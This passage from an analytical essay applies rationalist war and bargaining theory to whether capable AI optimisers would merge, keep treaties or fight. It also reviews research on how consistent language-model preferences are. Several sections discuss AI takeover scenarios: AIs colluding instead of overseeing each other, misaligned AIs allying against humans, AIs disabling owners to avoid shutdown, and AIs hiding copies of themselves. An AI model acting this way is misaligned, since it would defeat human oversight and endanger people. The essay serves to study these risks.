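Better planning would remove some of these difficulties, and Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal maximisers become alike as agents approach perfect optimality. He expects this to happen only once agents can plan in the real world as precisely as the chess program Stockfish plans its moves, which he considers well beyond superintelligence. On his view, the first claim could be true in that limit but a poor guide to agents that merge long before they reach it. Two maximisers could become one agent, as the third claim predicts, and that agent might still decide by markets and votes among parties that want different things.

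## When could two optimisers check each other without merging?

Two maximisers that would both gain from a merger may still not merge, because they can't agree on terms or because each fears that the other will cheat. The dispute between them can end in four ways:

| Outcome | Who remains | What keeps it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | One of the two | The winner's strength |
| Merger | A joint successor | Its only goals are the agreed ones |
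| Treaty | Both, with agreed shares | Each can see whether the other keeps the terms |
| Armed standoff | Both, without an agreement | Each expects to lose more than it gains by attacking |

The third claim implies that treaties and standoffs between optimisers won't last. Most of the theory about when they do last comes from political science, where the agents are states.

### A deal that beats war

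In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on a settlement beforehand.

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take the whole prize, and the fighting would destroy resources worth 0.1 on each side. A therefore expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. The width of this range, 0.2, is the total value the fighting would destroy.

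Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might still fail to agree. One is that each side has private information about its own strength. Suppose B thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, while A puts B's chance at 40%. If each side expects to lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting, B won't accept less than 55% of it and A won't accept less than 50%, which adds up to more than the whole prize.

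B can't solve this by telling A how strong it is. A weak B would also gain by claiming to be strong, so A has no reason to believe the claim. Proving its strength may also make B easier to beat. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew much more than Russia's about how well the Japanese army could fight, but explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

One participant in an online discussion of bargaining between AIs suggested that B could get round this by asking A to bind itself to give B a larger share if an agreed check confirmed B's hidden advantage. Critics replied that B would weaken its advantage just by mentioning it. They also thought that both sides would have to reveal everything to a neutral judge with enough control over their resources to prevent cheating. These arrangements would give the two AIs much of what they need to merge.

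### A promise that A would not keep

Fearon's other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but one of them can't bind itself to keep the deal later. Suppose the prize is worth 1 every year and a war would reduce each side's yearly total by 0.1. Next year A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 and stay there. A could then get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year by fighting, so it will accept nothing less. B can therefore expect at most 0.2 a year if it waits, compared with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 if it fights now.

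A would like to buy B off, but the most it can hand over before its strength grows is one year's prize. Over eight years, B would receive

1 + (7 × 0.2) = 2.4,

which is exactly what it expects from war, 8 × 0.3. If B looks more than eight years ahead, it will fight. A could offer B 0.35 a year for ever, and both would prefer that to war, but A would have no reason to keep paying once it was stronger. B can understand A's motives perfectly and still attack. It does so because of the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect A to attack.

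Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. If both sides are patient enough, bargaining breaks down when, in a single step, the amount one side could secure by fighting rises by more than the war would waste. In the example, the amount A could secure rises by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, and the war would waste only 0.2.

### Power that changes slowly

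Two agents are therefore more likely to keep each other in check if their relative power changes slowly. If A's rise takes ten years, A can let B have the whole prize for up to ten years. B might then accept peace even if it looks 80 years ahead, since 10 + (70 × 0.2) = 24, the same as 80 × 0.3. This is the best case for peace, because A will want to reduce B's share as A grows stronger. A could also give up some of its new strength. European states that gained territory used to let their rivals gain some too at times, and Fearon interprets this as an example of giving up strength so that rivals had less reason to attack.

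Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the power of AI systems could jump, because abilities sometimes appear suddenly as developers use more data and computing power, and because AI systems may help to improve themselves. He is writing about conflict between AIs and people, who can't improve as fast. Two AIs that both became ten times as capable might still have the same odds against each other, so a check between them is in more danger from an advance that only one of them has.

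In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that such a lead often won't be decisive, because resisting a rival usually takes less time than gaining the means to dominate it. Wu notes that nearly seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. The argument relies on cases like this one, so it gives little reassurance about a leader that could turn a discovery into power within weeks.

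### Attack and retaliation

Even if power is equal and steady, a large advantage for whoever attacks first can make peace impossible. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

In the first example, suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but only 0.45 if B does. A then needs a share of at least 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. These shares add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide, so no split satisfies both. If A's probabilities of winning are 0.65 and 0.55 instead, A needs 0.55 and B needs 0.35. These add up to 0.9, so they can agree.

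Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. Europe's powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and were at peace. He thinks such an advantage more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve. The range also narrows if attacking brings smaller losses than defending but no better chance of winning, though the two sides then don't face the gunslingers' commitment problem.

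Repeated dealings often help agents cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating. They don't help the gunslingers, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. Two optimisers can therefore check each other only if each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose a treaty gives A 60% of the prize and B the other 40%. If A launches a surprise attack, it wins everything unless B's forces survive, in which case it gets nothing. A gains by attacking only if B's forces have less than a 40% chance of surviving. B has less to lose by attacking, so A's forces need at least a 60% chance of surviving to deter it.

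An AI might make its retaliation more reliable by keeping working copies of itself in many secret places. But this would make a treaty harder to verify, because the other side couldn't tell how many copies there were or what they were doing.

### The cost of standing guard

Deterrence also requires spending every year. In the example with a yearly prize, if A and B split it 0.6 to 0.4 and each spends 0.15 a year on defence, A keeps 0.45 and B keeps 0.25. Both expect more from war, as long as the winner can then stop paying for defence. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war and cites President Eisenhower's worry in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war".

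A standoff is easier to sustain when defence takes fewer resources. This also weakens the case for merging, because one benefit of a merger is saving what each side spends on defence. If each side spends only 0.01 a year on defence, a joint successor that keeps the same split saves them very little.

### Stakes that two agents can share

Fearon thinks few disputes are over something so hard to divide that war is unavoidable. States can offer money or concessions on another issue, and in principle they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

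Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are always a commitment problem. If A and B draw lots and A has a 60% chance of winning, their expected payoffs are 0.6 and 0.4. War would be much the same lottery, but the losses from fighting would reduce those payoffs to 0.5 and 0.3. As with the weighted coin toss between the paperclip and staple AIs, the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

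Even if the loser accepted it, the winner of an all-or-nothing prize would control everything, so neither would check the other afterwards. For both to last with their own goals, each must value a partial share, as the AIs with square-root utilities do.

Some stakes are easy to divide but give power to whoever holds them. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands from Finland. The Finns refused partly because they feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Goldstein expects similar trouble over whether an AI may improve itself or whether people may keep an off switch, because any compromise on either question changes the balance of power.

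Powell discusses a later model by Fearon in which each piece of territory strengthens whoever controls it. If small concessions raise A's chance of winning only slightly, A keeps making demands, B keeps giving way, and they never fight. But if one concession would raise A's chance sharply, B may fight instead. In Powell's version, war destroys a fixed share of the prize. If that share is one fifth, war is certain only if A's chance of winning would jump by at least a quarter.

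Two AIs bargaining over computing power could avoid war by trading it in small amounts. But a long series of small concessions could leave one too weak to check the other.

### Reading the other agent's code

Most of these failures happen because one side can't see what the other has or what it will do later. Software agents might be able to show each other both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the payoffs are:

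| A player's choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so two ordinary maximisers both defect and get 1 each. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets 1 at most. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is stable. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

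This program is fragile, because a single extra space in one copy would make both defect. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs cooperate with each other if they can search long enough for a proof, although the reasoning may look circular. If a proof of mutual cooperation exists, each program will find it and cooperate, so the proof's conclusion will be true. The programs can prove this fact about themselves. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb then guarantees that the proof of mutual cooperation exists.

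Two agents that could do this would have something close to an ideal treaty. A could show B a program that will keep giving B 0.35 a year after A becomes stronger, so B would have no reason to attack. Both would keep their own goals. They would still have to bargain over the split, because such programs can enforce any division that both prefer to war.

One objection is that an agent may not run the code it displays. A paperclip maximiser could display the program of a reliable partner while running its own. One participant in the discussion of bargaining between AIs thought that more advanced agents would find it harder to prove their values to each other, because they would be better at faking them, and would therefore go to war. The participant later called this conclusion too strong.

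Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves so that others could verify they were trustworthy (*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). If this proved too difficult, two AIs could oversee the building of a third, as Dai had proposed, so that neither would have to trust what the other showed about itself.

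This moves the problem to the building stage. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, acknowledges that each AI might try to sabotage the shared system to favour its own values. The post suggests that cryptography might let the builders approve the system only if it has the values they agreed on, but does not explain how. Each side would also have to make sure that the other had not held back weapons or computers.

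The third system could be a referee that enforces a treaty while the other two continue to exist. But a referee able to restrain both would be more powerful than either, and they would have to trust it almost as much as they would have to trust a successor.

### When a treaty is better than a merger

Treaties and mergers require different kinds of verification. To keep a treaty, each side has to keep checking what the other does, such as how many weapons it builds. To merge, both must be sure of their successor's goals, but they may need to check only once. If behaviour is easy to observe and goals are hard to verify, two agents may be able to keep a treaty but not to merge. If they can verify goals reliably, they could do either, and merging would spare them further checks. If they can verify neither behaviour nor goals, they are left with a standoff or a war.

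The numbers from the earlier examples give a rough idea of how safe a merger has to be. Suppose a treaty gives A 0.6 of the prize, and A spends c of it on defence and monitoring. A joint successor would give A the full 0.6, but there is a probability q that B has rigged it and A gets nothing. A prefers to merge if

0.6(1 − q) > 0.6 − c, which means q < c ÷ 0.6.

A will accept a risk of up to 10% if c is 0.06, but less than 2% if c is 0.01. Two optimisers whose defences use few resources could therefore keep a treaty for a long time, even if they were fairly good at building trustworthy successors. They would have more reason to merge if monitoring started to use more resources or they became better at verifying goals.

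An optimiser cheated under a treaty can often recover by rearming or retaliating, whereas one cheated in a merger has already handed over its resources. This favours treaties as long as violations are small and each side notices them early. A treaty that allows a decisive surprise attack loses this advantage over a rigged merger, because the victim can't recover.

### Would capable AIs combine?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AIs to coordinate better than people can. They think a single AI might outgrow the others, or several AIs might build a joint successor or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. They find it hard to predict whether one dominant AI will emerge. They are more confident about attempts to set AIs against each other. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* predicts that AIs smart enough to matter would probably collude.

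Yudkowsky had made the same argument in an exchange with Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. He thought that if 20 entities much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to expect people to stop them. Drexler answered that researchers were using this argument to dismiss promising approaches, and that they needed something more like a theorem to do that, not a general appeal to smart entities.

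Drexler thinks a system can be intelligent, in the sense of being good at prediction or problem-solving, without being an agent that pursues long-term goals. On his view, people could use a diverse set of systems, each with a separate task and limited time and resources. A system that designs an engine and then stops has no stake in a joint successor. He also proposed using such systems to build strong defences before more dangerous systems appeared, so that the defenders would already hold most of the resources. Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but asked how they could stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

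Drexler mainly challenges the first claim. If the most capable systems don't become maximisers with far-reaching goals, the third claim doesn't apply to them. His position gives less reason to doubt that two maximisers would combine.

Another participant in the exchange argued that two AIs with different long-term plans for the universe are in a zero-sum contest, so any alliance between them will be temporary. The reply was that both would lose if people switched them off, but each would have an even chance of control if they allied against people and then tossed a coin for it. The participant who made the zero-sum argument answered that one AI could just as well ally with humanity against the other.

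*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives a reason to expect the AIs to ally with each other rather than with humans. It compares them to two rival colonial powers that meet a small tribe. The tribe tries to play them off against each other, but the powers talk with each other far more often and in more detail than with the tribe. Whenever the tribe makes one power an offer, the other has time to make a better one. A commenter replied that AIs whose goals partly matched human ones might form a coalition with people, and that the remaining AIs might then form a rival coalition.

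Both stories are about alliances, and allies need not merge. Two AIs that defeated a common enemy would still have to divide what they won. Whether they then merged, kept a treaty or fought would depend on how well they could verify each other and on which was growing faster.

Current AIs can't merge, and Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, expects their ability to act as one to improve gradually rather than suddenly. People would then see power concentrating over time and be able to respond. He thinks AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but he expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating. He therefore doesn't think people will have to deal with a perfectly united group of AIs while people are still in charge.

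Barnett also thinks that agents with different goals and unequal power usually benefit from law, because working within a legal system tends to be more efficient than fighting, even for the strong. Agents that coordinate especially well among themselves won't necessarily overthrow the system. A critic replied that gradual improvement doesn't stop sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as a single agent. Barnett's argument is therefore better evidence about the period before AIs can merge reliably than about what happens afterwards.

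Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting people's, just as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without other farmers thinking him a thief. On this view, a lasting legal order among AIs would be a counterexample to the third claim, but it wouldn't necessarily protect anyone too weak to help enforce it.

### When one side is human

Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a possible war between AIs and people. He considers only cases where their power is roughly comparable, because the model explains little about conflicts in which one side is vastly stronger. In those cases, he expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because an AI's test scores don't show how likely it is to win a war and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. He recommends measuring AI capabilities better and limiting their increases so that the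 balance of power doesn't shift too quickly.

Goldstein also worries that the two sides would struggle to keep a war limited. Human enemies have sometimes stopped at a coastline or spared cities without an explicit agreement, because both could see the same obvious limit. AIs may have no cities or territory of their own. Goldstein gives these payoffs for each side:

| One side's choice | The other fights a limited war | The other fights a total war |
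|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two optimisers do best if both hold back, but each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Without a limit that both recognise, they may not be that confident in each other.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that today's law would put people and human-level AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. If an AI's goals differed from its owners' goals, the owners would want to shut it down or reprogram it, and it would have reason to stop them. Each side would do best to disable the other first, although both would be better off at peace. An ordinary contract to keep the peace wouldn't help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the victim couldn't sue.

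Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. For example, an AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing power. Each contract would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides slightly better off. Over time, the expected value of future trade could exceed what either side would gain by attacking.

Trade can give two sides a reason to keep each other alive, which the gunslingers didn't have. Suppose an AI gets 0.45 a year from a peaceful division and could expect 0.5 from war. Without trade, it would fight. If trade with people adds 0.1 a year, peace gives it 0.55, while war still gives it only 0.5 because destroying its trading partner would end the trade.

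Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that to last longer than many people assume. Even if AIs became better at every kind of work, their time might be so valuable that they would pay people to do the less valuable tasks. But an AI that could win a war would also compare what it gained from human work with what it could gain by taking the land and energy that people use. If taking them were worth more, trade alone would not keep the peace.

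## Do more capable AI models behave more like consistent maximisers?

If capability pushes systems towards consistency, more capable AI models should already be more consistent than weaker ones. Researchers have looked for this in language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions. Some researchers asked models to choose between outcomes, which can show whether a model's answers fit one ranking. Others gave models tasks, which can show whether that ranking affects how they act. Others tested whether a model that fails keeps failing in the same way. A model could look consistent on one of these tests but not the others.

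### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

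Models sometimes change their answers, so the researchers fitted a formula that allows for variation. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0, and both have a variance of 1, the model should pick the kayak about 76% of the time. If the kayak's average rises to 3, that becomes 98%.

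Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models looked more consistent in several ways:

- They expressed firmer preferences and more often kept them when the options swapped places.
- In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen groups of three outcomes formed a cycle.
- The fitted utilities predicted more of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting.
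- The utility of a lottery came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as expected-utility theory requires.

The last pattern also appeared when nobody stated the odds. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to a weighted average of its utilities for individual candidates winning.

Larger models also seemed to value some things as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, the larger the model, the more closely its utilities for two starting points matched the chance that each would lead to a good ending. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as making promotion less likely after hard work.

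Ngo had objected that nobody could say what a preference was inside a real machine. Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this objection by training simple predictors to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. The predictors worked better on larger models. But they were trained on the model's own choices, so the method still relies on behaviour to identify the preferences.

### What a forced choice can't record

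When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In either order, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as an expression of indifference and count such cases as 50–50, which makes the utility functions fit much better.

The model could also give the same answers if its preferences were incomplete, like the career-chooser's. Such a model might still answer "A" at $3,001 or even $4,000, whereas an indifferent model would take the extra money. Sums as far apart as $1,000 and $10,000 can't distinguish the two cases, so the experiment doesn't rule out incomplete preferences.

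One result even counts against consistency. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Larger models tended to fit this curve better. Humans often discount the future this way too, and it can make them change their minds as time passes.

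Suppose an agent divides each sum by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the delay in months.

| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,080 | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now or $1,080 in one month | 1,000 | 982 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 in 12 months or $1,080 in 13 | 455 | 470 | $1,080 |

If it chooses to wait for the $1,080, it will want to switch back a year later, and someone could charge it for both decisions. Mazeika and colleagues did not test for such reversals, because one option was always immediate. They emphasise that a hyperbolic curve gives more weight to the distant future.

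### Improving one option step by step

A utility function that fits one set of choices may fail on the next. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested whether models' preferences extend to new versions of the same outcomes. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from worst to best. They kept 100 ladders after people and GPT-5.5 had checked them.

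They then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers a mild recession to some fixed outcome should also prefer an even milder recession to that outcome. A model passed a comparison if its rate of choosing the ladder's statement never fell from one step to the next. The table gives the share of comparisons that several models passed, with and without the ability to reason at length before answering.

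| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%, even though the models picked the better version about 97% of the time when they directly compared two steps of the same ladder.

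In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. Nano with reasoning beat the full model without it, and Mini beat the full model both with and without reasoning. Reasoning made much less difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of size, because companies often train small models to imitate larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this training may make the small models more consistent.

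The test is strict, since one fall in six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, an average score of 59.5% would mean that models got about 92% of steps right. But a model also passes if it gives the same answer at every step. Opus 4.6's choices changed little from step to step, and with reasoning on they showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any configuration. This is not a fault in the model, since a firm preference needn't change when an option improves slightly, but its high score may partly come from comparisons in which the ladder made no difference. Reasoning also reduced the share of reliable trends in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may have the same explanation.

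### Several rankings in one model

The remaining inconsistency could be random noise around a single ranking, or it could have a pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for a pattern in the inconsistencies of seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared every pair in a set of 50 items for each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a driverless car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

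One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but it would also sacrifice the old woman to save the athlete.

The researchers tested whether noise could explain such cases. If each item has a fixed score, and every choice adds the same kind of random noise to each score, the probabilities must follow a rule. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. They still did so when the researchers analysed each question wording and option order separately.

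However, preferences that fit Mazeika and colleagues' formula can break this rule, because the formula lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for A and 0.5 for B and C. B then beats C 92% of the time, but A, which ranks above both, beats C only 83% of the time. The rule fails even though the model has just one ranking. The formula can't produce a cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's, though, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

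Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use one of them for each answer. Suppose it uses each of these three a third of the time:

| Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. The individual rankings are consistent, but together they produce a cycle.

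The researchers fitted up to five rankings to each model's answers and calculated the effective number of rankings. This number is 1 if the model uses a single ranking and 2 if it uses two equally often. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking for moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes, but about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B had nearly five for moral dilemmas, though this figure is less certain because the method became less accurate at five rankings in tests on artificial data. Several rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as one, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

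Later, larger models did not always have fewer rankings. For jokes, the number fell from about two in Qwen 2.5 14B to one in Qwen 3.6 35B, but rose from one in Gemma 3 12B to three in Gemma 4 31B.

Such a model resembles a committee of subagents, except that it picks one member to decide each time instead of giving every member a veto. But several rankings need not mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The difference presumably reflects an error about Denver's population rather than conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that related errors across comparisons could look like separate rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred.

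### How these results can all be right

The experiments differ in how similar their options are. The *Utility Engineering* outcomes range from kayaks to asteroid strikes, so many pairs are easy to rank. Ajayi and colleagues deliberately made neighbouring steps similar, and Chawla and colleagues compared items of a single kind. A model could rank very different options consistently and still be inconsistent when the options are similar.

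The measures differ too. Mazeika and colleagues measured how much of a model's behaviour one ranking captures, whereas Chawla and colleagues tested whether the choices it fails to predict are random. One ranking could predict 95% of choices while the other 5% followed a clear pattern. Even a cycle rate just under 1% would mean about 200,000 cycles in a set of 500 outcomes, which contains more than 20 million groups of three.

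The studies may disagree about the effect of capability partly because they tested different ranges of models. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, which may have struggled to understand some of the questions. Better comprehension would make answers more consistent on any subject, including city populations. Ajayi and colleagues mostly tested much more capable models and found no steady increase in consistency with size. Consistency might therefore rise quickly as models learn to understand the questions and then level off, but no single experiment has measured it across the whole range.

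The proprietary models in *Utility Engineering* date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 experiments used newer ones, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but AI companies have since released more capable models.

### From choices to actions

Even a perfectly consistent set of answers may have little to do with what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the rankings carry over to open-ended questions, but the models still only had to name an option.

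Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Some outcomes were policies, and others were numbers of lives saved, either of people from different countries or religions or of different animals. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, scored 93.6%.

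The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The researchers paired work for outcomes in the top third of a model's own ranking with work for outcomes in the bottom third. Three AI judges, who couldn't see which outcome would be funded, picked the better piece in each of 8,400 pairs. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt.

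| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers a harmful prize | Offers no prize | 40.5% |

The result for preferred prizes is no better than chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference.

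A maximiser wouldn't necessarily do better work for a better prize. If it has no reason to save effort, it will do its best for any prize it wants. But in the second comparison, both prompts offered funding for care at a children's hospital, and the models still wrote better when urged to, so they weren't doing their best without the urging. Perhaps they didn't care about the prize, didn't believe the offer or didn't connect it with the quality of their writing. The harmful prizes did affect their work, so they didn't ignore the offers altogether. But training against helping with harm could produce that effect even if the models weren't weighing outcomes.

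The rankings may still influence other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier experiment in which models' preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks. A ranking might affect what a model recommends without making it work towards that outcome.

This gap also matters for Bensinger's argument that agents will want to fix their goals. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model liked each future. Larger models tended to rate a reversal lower when they held the original preference more strongly. If the argument is right, we would expect an agent to say this, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show present models actually resisting changes to their values.

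### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model that pursues the wrong goal consistently should make the same mistakes repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often models do this by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it's 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

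Take a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A, and record each reply as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Using squared distances, the split looks like this:

| Replies in 100 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 50 times, B 50 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 90 times, B 10 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model is by far the most reliable, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. A rise in error-incoherence may therefore mean only that training has removed a model's consistent mistakes faster than its occasional ones. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the measure based on logarithms, but found similar patterns with squared distances.

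Error-incoherence is different from having inconsistent preferences. The ice-cream agent has circular preferences, but it always gives the same answer for the same two flavours, so its answers have no variance. A quantilizer scores actions consistently, but its choices vary because it picks at random from the highest-scoring ones. Measuring error-incoherence also requires a correct answer to compare with, and there is no correct preference between a kayak and a parrot.

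### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and since followed by more capable models. The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

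On all of these tests, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but more of their error came from variance. This doesn't prove that reasoning for longer makes a model less predictable, because a model that gets confused may both write more and reach an unusual answer.

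When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This fits better with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning usually makes choices more consistent. Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence more. For o4-mini, averaging ten answers cut the variance to about a tenth and left the bias unchanged. A system can average several answers before responding to a question, but it can't average several attempts at an irreversible action.

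Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The share of those errors that came from variance fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed about the same or rose, although the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but in Llama 3 models the share didn't rise with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

### Training a model to imitate an optimiser

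Hägele and colleagues also built a controlled case in which they knew the goal exactly. They wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by moving downhill, much as the square-root program does, but it adjusts four numbers instead of one. They then trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate the program's steps by predicting strings of digits.

After training, each model took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

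The larger models were still better optimisers by Flint's definition, because they came closer to the target from the same starting points. They had also learned only to copy individual steps. Reinforcement learning could have rewarded them for reaching the lowest point, which might have taught them to notice and correct their own drift.

The idea for these experiments came from an earlier survey by one of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function could explain each one's behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey had only 11 people ranking, and it is evidence about their impressions more than about behaviour. People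 may also know of more contradictions in a famous human's life than in a beetle's, which could make the human seem less coherent.

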